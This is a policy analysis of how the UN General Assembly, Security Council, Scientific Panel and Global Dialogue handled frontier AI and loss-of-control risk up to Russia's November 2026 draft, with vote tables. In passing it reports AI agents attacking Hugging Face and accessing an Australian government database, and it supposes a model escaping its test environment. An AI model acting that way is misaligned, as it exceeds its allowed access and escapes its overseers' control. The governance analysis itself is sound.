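| Outcome | Names the danger? | Duty on developers? | Body with powers? | Source of knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | None reported | No | No | No |
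| China-led resolution, July 2024 | None reported | No | No | No |
| Advisory Body's final report, September 2024 | Not in its seven main proposals | No | No | Proposed a panel |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | No | No | No | Promised a panel |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, the Scientific Panel |
| Co-Chairs' summary of the Dialogue, July 2026 | Not among its areas of agreement | No | No | No |

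**The March 2024 resolution** was the General Assembly's first on regulating AI. More than 120 other states backed the American draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution called for respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. Including design and development was useful in principle, because a model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face later showed. But the resolution was not binding, and the news report mentions neither loss of control nor frontier models.

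**The July 2024 resolution**, proposed by China, aimed to give all countries equal opportunities to use AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said his government had proposed it because the technological gap between developed and developing countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Both 2024 resolutions were non-binding and focused on civilian AI. The Associated Press, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, took them as a sign that the United States and China were cooperating despite their rivalry.

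**The Advisory Body's final report** was expert advice, so member states never voted on its contents. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the report's seven proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for training, a fund, a data framework and an AI office in the Secretariat. Member states have turned the panel and the dialogue into permanent bodies. None of the seven was specifically about frontier AI or would have had power over a developer.

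In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to creating the proposed panel, according to the history on the UN's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page. The Compact sets no limits on advanced models.

**Resolution 79/325** is the only outcome with a clear "yes" in the table. The speeches after its adoption suggest that governments supported it for different reasons. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted training, resources and a full part in making the rules. It warned that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up these priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, valued the Panel's scientific independence and outside groups' participation in the Dialogue. Neither country raised loss of control in the remarks summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts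 on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and registered its "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations. The vote was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The Panel is a group of scientists with no power to make companies hand over documents, but the American representative called it a major overreach of the UN's mandate and said that her government would not give up authority over AI to international bodies.

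**The Co-Chairs' summary** is the only formal outcome of the Geneva Dialogue, and governments did not negotiate it. It has still had some effect, since delegations argued in November about whether Russia had quoted it selectively. If advocates get a sentence on frontier AI into the 2027 summary, a government could try to use that sentence in a later draft.

### A demand for human control, but over nuclear weapons

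The Assembly has used much firmer language about AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, a subject that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may address. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution that "demanded" human control and oversight of those systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

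Of these texts, this one comes closest to what advocates wanted, because it explicitly demands human control. But it covers military uses of AI, and a company training a general-purpose model could comply without changing anything. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five permanent members of the Security Council, voted against it. Britain's vote is awkward because its government had warned the Assembly in 2023 about losing control of machines, although it may have objected to other parts of the text, such as the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

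A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. Under it, governments will hold informal exchanges in Geneva, but it too creates no duty.

### What did Russia propose in November 2026?

The draft that split the membership went to the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee on economic and development questions. Russia presented it as supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to its mission's statement in 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

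Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the purpose was to review the two bodies' first year and confirm that member states supported them. Most of what is publicly known about the 13 points comes from him and his mission. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports that they affirm the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. They also call for technology transfer, stronger technical capacity in developing countries, protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty" (broadly, a state's control over its own data and technology). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes letting a few countries and corporations monopolize AI, and excludes military uses. The draft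 also includes a clause on respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life.

None of these accounts mentions loss of control, tests of advanced models or duties for developers. The draft would support the existing Panel, but the accounts don't suggest that it would give the Panel new powers.

The clause against monopoly comes closest to a frontier risk, because Yoshua Bengio had told the Security Council that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few hands. The draft's remedy is to spread the technology more widely, which could weaken a monopoly but would not help make a powerful model controllable.

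Affirming the UN's "coordinating" role also fits Russia's position in 2023, when it opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, because coordinating discussion does not involve overseeing anyone.

### Who objected, and why?

Chumakov said that during the negotiations other states had accused Russia of setting up parallel talks, quoting the Co-Chairs' summary selectively and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages but kept the emphasis on development. These cuts were not enough to satisfy the critics. The table gives the explanations reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on the UN's press release.

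| Speaker | Vote | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process too early |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
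| Mexico | For | States should respect the mandates they gave the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue |

The American objection was probably about open source, given the complaints Chumakov described. Ireland was probably thinking of the coming review of the Compact, which the 2027 Dialogue will feed into. The British objection is circular, because Britain's own opposition was part of the reason the text lacked consensus.

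Chumakov explained it differently, saying that some states had opposed making aid to developing countries a priority and expressing concern about the concentration of technology. Procedural complaints can hide objections to the substance, but the European Union's members had joined the consensus on China's 2024 resolution about access, which is evidence that they can accept a text on that subject. Zambia's abstention is also hard to explain his way, because Zambia complained about missing money for the kind of country the draft was supposed to help.

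The vote is a poor guide to which governments want the UN to deal with frontier AI. Norway, Canada and Australia had signed the September call to explore a UN institution for it, but two months later they voted against the Russian draft, which affirmed the UN's role. China and India had not signed the call, but they voted for the draft. So did Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). A government could want strong international tests of frontier models and still reject the draft, or it could vote for the draft to get better access to technology without caring about loss of control.

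### The count

The committee voted on 24 November. The Russian mission gives that date, and Sputnik published its report shortly before midnight New York time that day. EconoTimes gives the 25th, the date of the UN's press release.

The draft passed with 79 votes in favour and 57 against, according to all the reports. The Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes gives 47 and attributes the figure to the UN. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the number of states voting or abstaining to 183, in line with the other votes EconoTimes lists (183 on a text about sand and dust storms and 184 on one about trade). With 42 abstentions, the total would be only 178. However, the trade text also drew 47 abstentions, so EconoTimes may have copied that number by mistake.

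| Text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led and China-led resolutions, 2024 | No vote | | |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No vote | | |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Appointment of the Panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian draft in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47, or 42 in Russian accounts |

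Mills called this the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded, and no other vote in the table had close to 57 states against. Chumakov claimed that most delegations did not believe the arguments of the countries trying to delay decisions. But the 79 states that voted in favour were about 41 per cent of the UN's members, and more states voted against or abstained.

The draft still needs a vote in the full Assembly, which Russia expected in December. Mills, writing on 2 December, reported only the committee's decision. The full Assembly usually confirms committee decisions, since the same states sit in both. A text about AI and development should need only a simple majority, and the draft won 58 per cent of the votes cast in committee.

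### Knowledge, agenda and obligation

People who raised frontier risk at the UN have made progress in two ways. Governments now have a regular source of information, because the Panel must report every year, and it has also written a brief specifically about losing control of AI. The subject has also reached the agenda of powerful bodies. In September 2026, the Security Council heard two company heads discuss it. At the Council's first meeting on AI, three years earlier, Britain's own speech had barely mentioned it.

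Neither kind of progress requires a developer to do anything. If a company found that its newest model could escape its test environment, none of the six outcomes would require it to tell the UN, let inspectors in or stop training, though national or European law might impose some of those duties.

Scientific findings can later lead to treaty obligations. The UN created its climate panel in 1988, and governments agreed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. The Scientific Panel's definition of loss of control could likewise give negotiators a starting point if they ever draft rules on it. But the climate convention set few firm limits on emissions, so even a quick treaty on AI would not guarantee strong obligations.

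### What can advocates take credit for?

The fact that advocates asked for something before it happened does not prove that they influenced it. The case for influence is stronger only if a formal power, a person or a document connects their work with the result.

The Security Council's agenda easily meets this test. The Council's presidency let Britain call its first meeting on AI in 2023 and let France call the one on frontier risks in 2026. The researchers and executives who spoke there needed an invitation, so they deserve less credit for the meetings than for what governments heard at them.

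What the Scientific Panel wrote about control can also be traced to the Bletchley summit, through Bengio and the International AI Safety Report. The Scientific Advisory Board's reading list includes papers by Apollo. These links connect advocates to UN documents, but not to UN decisions. The Panel might have written its September brief even without Bengio, because a panel on AI could hardly have ignored the OpenAI incident.

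The Panel's existence is much harder to credit to safety organisations. The idea had other sources before they asked for a panel in 2023, and governments later rejected much of the Oxford researchers' design. Safety organisations may have strengthened support for a panel, but the evidence does not show that the proposal would have failed without them.

The Assembly's demand for human control of nuclear command systems also followed requests from advocates. Participants in the 2023 consultation had asked the UN to consider a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, and the Red Lines appeal gave such a ban as an example less than three months before the Assembly voted. But governments and disarmament groups had their own reasons to worry about nuclear weapons, and the UN's account of the vote mentions neither the consultation nor the appeal.

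Explaining the Finnish and Norwegian call, Jonas Gahr Støre said he was responding to concerns from the AI companies' own representatives. The written submissions of 2023 and 2024 had asked for many of the same things, but he did not name them as his reason.

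## Why has the warning moved UN decisions so little?

Two explanations fit the record best. Since 2025 the United States has refused to accept any UN authority over AI, so the UN has had no realistic way to bind most of the leading developers. And the governments that worry about losing control of AI have mostly made their firm proposals outside the UN. Nobody has reported a General Assembly draft on the subject from any of them. Developing countries want access to AI, which explains much of what UN texts contain, but not why no government offered a separate text on safety.

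There are four other explanations to consider, or parts of explanations. The table gives a prediction for each of the six.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| Most members want access to AI first | Texts full of technology and training, and little support for safety |
| The leading AI powers refuse UN authority | Stronger decisions while those powers were friendly to the UN, and weaker ones afterwards |
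| Sympathetic governments worked elsewhere | Firm proposals outside the UN, and mostly speeches inside it |
| Safety organisations were few, late and inexperienced | Better results for experienced groups with comparable requests |
| Consensus drafting removes disputed words | Wording on advanced AI in early drafts that is missing from the final texts |
| The danger seemed speculative | New decisions after real incidents |

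### Did most members want access first?

The UN AI Advisory Body found that by September 2024, 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries had joined all seven.

This finding reflects exclusion more than choice, because the sample included a statement by the G7, which most countries could not have joined however much they cared about AI. But it helps explain how these governments behave at the UN. If the General Assembly is the only place where a country has a vote on AI, its diplomats will probably spend their time there on issues that the richer countries' agreements left out.

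Many governments were more concerned about access to AI. The Advisory Body found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. According to CADE, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" at the Security Council's debate in September 2025. Sierra Leone's foreign minister compared AI with earlier technologies that had harmed Africa, and Algeria pointed to the continent's poor internet coverage.

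The Group of 77 and China took the same position in negotiations. In August 2025 Iraq asked for equitable access on the group's behalf, according to the United Nations summary. Six months later Uruguay, also speaking for the group, asked for international frameworks that would guarantee developing countries a fair role in governing AI. Cuba made a similar point in November 2026, after the Russian draft had divided the membership.

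The first half of the prediction is correct, since their priorities appear in the Global Digital Compact. Just Security lists commitments to help developing countries build their AI capacity and to develop open AI models, and a request that the Secretary-General find voluntary ways to pay for training and resources.

Some developing countries have also supported international action on AI. Mozambique and Ecuador were more open to binding rules in 2023 than Britain was, and Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in 2026. The resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems won 118 votes. There are far fewer rich countries than that, so dozens of developing countries must have voted for it. At the 2025 Council debate, Panama asked for a global framework on transparency and accountability in AI.

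Countries without frontier developers also have little to lose from rules on frontier developers. A Somali delegate's vote for compulsory tests of the most capable models would impose no cost on any Somali company. The delegate might worry that the tests would make AI more expensive or delay its arrival, but the resolution's sponsor could address that by promising access in the same text. The Assembly votes on many subjects every autumn, so developing countries could also vote for one resolution on access and another on safety, but nobody has put the safety resolution to a vote.

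### Did the leading AI powers refuse?

The American position changed completely in less than two years. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted the first American resolution on AI. Vice President Harris wrote that technology with global impact "requires global action" and called the text a historic step toward clear international norms (Harris, 2024, *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*). That September, President Joe Biden told the Assembly there might be "no greater test of our leadership than how we deal with AI". Biden also called the steps taken so far "just the tip of the iceberg", according to Surasky. In December the United States convened a Security Council meeting on AI, and António Guterres thanked it for doing so, according to the UN Security Council record.

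Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but his government did not immediately oppose the UN's AI plans. On 26 August it let the Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, although it was willing to be the only country opposed to a text that day. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

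A month later Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that Washington did not consider the UN the right venue and wanted countries to keep control of their own policies. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, 19 months after Harris had asked for global action, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

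In February 2026 the United States opposed the appointment of the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the US argument that the UN should concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the October statement was addressed to the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and Kratsios had been speaking in the Security Council. Both bodies deal mainly with peace and security, so the US objection is to UN authority over AI in any forum.

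The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace gave a better reason. She said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence to promote their vision of controlled surveillance societies, Shorouk reported. China and Russia have votes in the Assembly and vetoes in the Council, so a UN regulator could give them some power over American companies. That is a reason to limit what a regulator may do and who runs it, but a much weaker reason to object to a panel of scientists who can only write reports.

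Russia has come to accept the UN as a place to discuss AI, preferably civilian AI, but it still resists limits. In July 2023 it doubted that the Security Council should discuss AI. By February 2026 it was voting for the Panel's members, and in November it sponsored a text supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. But 72news reported that Russia's UN ambassador saw no reason for additional restrictions on military AI.

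China does not fit this explanation, at least in its speeches. In 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of establishing widely recognised international rules and of a significant role for the UN. The following year Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). China usually connects this support to development. In February 2026, for instance, it asked the Panel to treat training and resources for poorer countries as a "core issue".

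It is hard to know how much UN authority China would accept. Inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres or models, but American opposition has allowed China to support the UN without having to say whether it would let them in.

American hostility to the UN also fits the timing poorly as an explanation. It cannot explain why the texts of 2024 were weak, because the United States was friendly to the UN then. That year the Assembly adopted two resolutions and the Compact. Biden's government wrote one of these texts, and none of them placed a duty on developers. The UN's only new institutions for AI came after Trump took office. The United States then lost the vote on the Panel's members heavily, and its allies in Europe and Asia voted with the majority.

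American refusal matters much more for binding rules. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, and a treaty it didn't join would not cover most of the leading developers. Other states would also oppose giving a UN body strong powers. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, stressed sovereignty, as the United States did when it objected to the Panel, and the Russian draft of 2026 affirmed "digital sovereignty". A proposal for UN inspectors with a right of entry would probably lose many of the votes that the proposal for a scientific panel won.

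### Did sympathetic governments work elsewhere?

Britain chose a separate forum for AI safety before it knew how other countries would respond at the UN. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit weeks before the Security Council met in July 2023. Britain was therefore not reacting to a defeat at the UN, though it may have expected little from it.

European governments have agreed to binding law on AI, though not at the UN. In September 2024 Alain Berset, head of the Council of Europe, used the UN's Summit of the Future to invite states to sign his organisation's new convention, which Just Security called the first legally binding global treaty on AI. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not loss of control. But it shows that some governments that accepted a non-binding Compact that month were willing to accept legal duties in another organisation.

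By 2026, governments were commonly pursuing AI governance outside the UN as well as within it. The Center on International Cooperation described AI governance as moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's own young institutions. Britain's most detailed plan was for the G20, and France's was for companies that signed up voluntarily.

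Sympathetic governments did put real work into the Panel's independence at the UN. In February 2026 Cyprus spoke for the European Union's 27 members and 15 other states, including Canada, Norway and South Korea, and asked the Panel's members to uphold scientific excellence. Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. These governments wanted the UN to produce reliable knowledge about AI, but they asked much less of it on setting limits.

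Some governments also looked for ways around the need for unanimity. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term on the Security Council, Slovenia issued a statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. A statement by the whole Council would have needed American agreement, so the four governments probably settled for a joint statement of their own. American refusal may be why some of the later work took place outside the UN, although it cannot explain Britain's choice in 2023.

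The lack of a draft resolution is harder to excuse. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and countries that are not great powers can prepare resolutions there, as Austria, Costa Rica and Mexico did on autonomous weapons in 2023. The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call, or Britain before them, could have proposed a two-page resolution asking governments to report serious AI incidents. There was a case for waiting, because the draft might have failed and a public defeat could have set the idea back for years, but without a draft other governments have nothing to adopt.

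### Were safety organisations too few and too late?

There is little public evidence about safety organisations' UN staff and accreditation, so this explanation can only be tested indirectly. Many participants in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 consultation had not heard of the Compact process before, which gives the explanation some support, although the Simon Institute already worked with diplomats in Geneva.

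Rights groups, by comparison, have experience at the UN. APC, for example, has held official consultative status there since 1995, which allows it to attend many meetings and submit statements. That experience may have helped, since rights groups' concerns appear in the Compact. According to Just Security, the Compact recognises AI's risks to privacy and commits states to handling data in line with international law.

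But the experienced groups did not get their toughest requests either. ARTICLE 19 had asked the Advisory Body for a ban on remote biometric identification, and APC had asked it for a halt to risky development beyond a threshold. Neither is in the Compact. More staff and a longer history at the UN might have helped safety organisations get a sentence into the text, but probably not a limit on what companies may build.

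Rights groups could also draw on agreed language, an advantage the others could not gain by lobbying. Most governments had ratified human rights treaties long before AI negotiations began, so a diplomat could copy a phrase on privacy from a text that every delegation already accepted. There was no similar phrase to copy for AI that evades its operators.

One clause of the Compact suggests that a well-placed call for companies to test models for dangerous capabilities might have succeeded. The clause asks technology companies to address harmful AI content, such as hate speech, by building safeguards into the training of their models and labelling the output. Negotiators were therefore willing to tell companies, in non-binding language, how to train AI, and a call for testing would have fitted the same format. The evidence does not show whether any delegation proposed one and met resistance,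 or whether no organisation had persuaded a delegation to try.

Inexperience may have lost safety organisations some wording in 2024. Advocates have since become better organised, but the Red Lines campaign has still not won an agreement between governments, so inexperience is a poor explanation for what happened in 2026.

### Did consensus drafting remove disputed words?

Negotiators removed one word that mattered for frontier AI, "capabilities". In September 2024 the Advisory Body recommended a yearly report on AI's "capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties". The Compact, adopted the same month, promised a panel to assess impacts, risks and opportunities. The word returned in the zero draft of resolution 79/325 but was not in the adopted text. Spain and Costa Rica led the many months of talks between the two texts, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*,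 from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The final wording thus went back to the three subjects in the Compact. Diplomats call such wording "agreed language". Once every government has accepted a phrase, negotiators can reuse it without reopening the argument, whereas a new word needs approval from capitals. A tired delegation at the end of a long negotiation can keep a new word out simply by preferring the old one, even if nobody is hostile to the new one.

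Other parts of the Advisory Body's plan shrank as well:

| Subject | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capabilities | Part of the yearly report | Not named |
| New risks | Separate reports as they emerge | Thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
| Serious incidents | States share them voluntarily at the Dialogue | Not among the Dialogue's seven subjects |
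| Meetings of the Dialogue | Two a year, one of them more about risks | One a year |

The loss of incident-sharing looks particularly serious after the summer of 2026. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to tell each other about AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". That would have given governments an established place to discuss such cases, though it would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia that its agent had accessed a government database.

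The published texts show what disappeared but not who objected or why. Some changes may have been made to save money, since two meetings cost more than one. The Advisory Body's recommendations on the Panel and the Dialogue also did not mention loss of control, so negotiators working from them had no such phrase to delete.

Majorities can also remove language from a draft. In November 2024, when the Assembly's Second Committee was considering a draft resolution on information technology, Hungary, for the European Union, proposed restoring deleted references to international law. The proposal was defeated by 100 votes to 66. The United States then proposed restoring a reference using wording from the Compact, which the whole membership had adopted two months earlier. That proposal was defeated by 107 to 57, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including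 on Achieving Gender Equality*.

The committee then approved the whole draft without a vote, so the final result does not show that members had disagreed. The amendments did not concern frontier AI, but they show that a majority can change even agreed language.

Sponsors who give up on consensus can keep strong language in a resolution, but only if they want it there to begin with. The sponsors of the resolution on nuclear command systems kept the word "demanded" and accepted a divided vote. Russia also accepted a divided vote in November 2026, but no account of its draft mentions control of advanced AI.

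### What did the incidents of 2026 change?

Before 2026, a diplomat could reasonably regard loss of control over AI as only a prediction. At the Council's September 2025 debate, speakers linked an existential threat to the misuse of AI or its use as a weapon, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Yoshua Bengio warned at that meeting of irreversible loss of control, but he had no real case to describe.

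The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments a real example of the danger, and frontier AI was a leading subject at the UN that September. If doubt had been the main obstacle, decisions should have followed.

The warnings have not moved UN decisions so far. The AI text that reached a vote in November was mainly about access to the technology. In the same week, governments heard about dangerous uses of AI in a different chamber, the Security Council. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reported.

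The November vote is a limited test of the warning's influence. The Second Committee handles development, so a text on access was likely there, and Russia wrote it. A government that wanted rules for frontier AI might have chosen a different committee or waited for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The vote also came only two months after the general debate, and the Finnish and Norwegian call had asked states to explore an institution, not to create one that autumn.

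Even so, the events of 2026 weaken one explanation, that governments were only waiting for proof. Some proof arrived, and it changed speeches much more than UN texts. A permanent loss of control is still speculative, since people stopped OpenAI's agents, but governments did not need to settle whether it could happen before requiring companies to report incidents that already had.

There is now stronger evidence that American refusal is one reason, since the United States still rejected global governance at the Security Council even after an American company's agents had attacked others. There is also stronger evidence that governments' work outside the UN is a reason, since Britain and France made their next plans outside it.

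Developing countries also kept their priorities after the incidents, as Zambia's complaint about funding showed. But better advocacy looks less important than it did before, because by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the warning. They had far more access to governments than any safety organisation, and their warning led to no UN decision either.

### Was the UN right to put other needs first?

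There is a good case that it was. Training, computing power and data in local languages would bring benefits that officials can describe now, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The UN may also be better suited to this work. The most capable models come from a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, and those two governments could restrain the companies without asking the other 191 member states. The 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives have few places besides the UN to ask for help. On this view, the Assembly should handle access and leave frontier safety to the countries with frontier developers.

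This division of labour would work if the countries with developers did their part and if accidents stayed within their borders. Australia's experience is a reason to doubt the second condition. The Advisory Body argued in 2024 that governance must be global to detect and respond to incidents that cross jurisdictions. People in countries without an AI industry would share the consequences of a catastrophe, and the UN is where their governments can demand protection.

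Putting access first also does not justify omitting safety measures that need few resources. Sharing reports of serious incidents would take no computing power away from developing countries, and small governments would probably gain the most from the warnings because they have the fewest specialists. The case for putting access first is much stronger against a pause in AI development, which could delay useful products, than against anything the Advisory Body proposed.

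### Is it too soon to judge?

The UN has moved quickly on AI by its own standards. The Scientific Panel went from recommendation to first report in less than two years. Work on autonomous weapons has been slower. Governments began discussing them at the UN in Geneva in 2014. In 2025 Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026, but 72news reported in November 2026 that UN discussion of regulating AI weapons had been put off until 2028.

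Two or three years is therefore too short to conclude that the UN will never regulate frontier AI. A lack of binding rules by the end of 2026 would be normal for almost any new danger. But the governments most worried about control have had time to propose at least a non-binding text, which they could decide to do without waiting for a negotiation, and they have not yet done so.

Slow negotiation is also harder to justify for AI than for most subjects. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observed that many of the UN's procedures date from the age of telegrams, while the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree. If AI surpasses most people in five to ten years, as Bengio thinks it could, negotiations as slow as the talks on autonomous weapons would still be going on.
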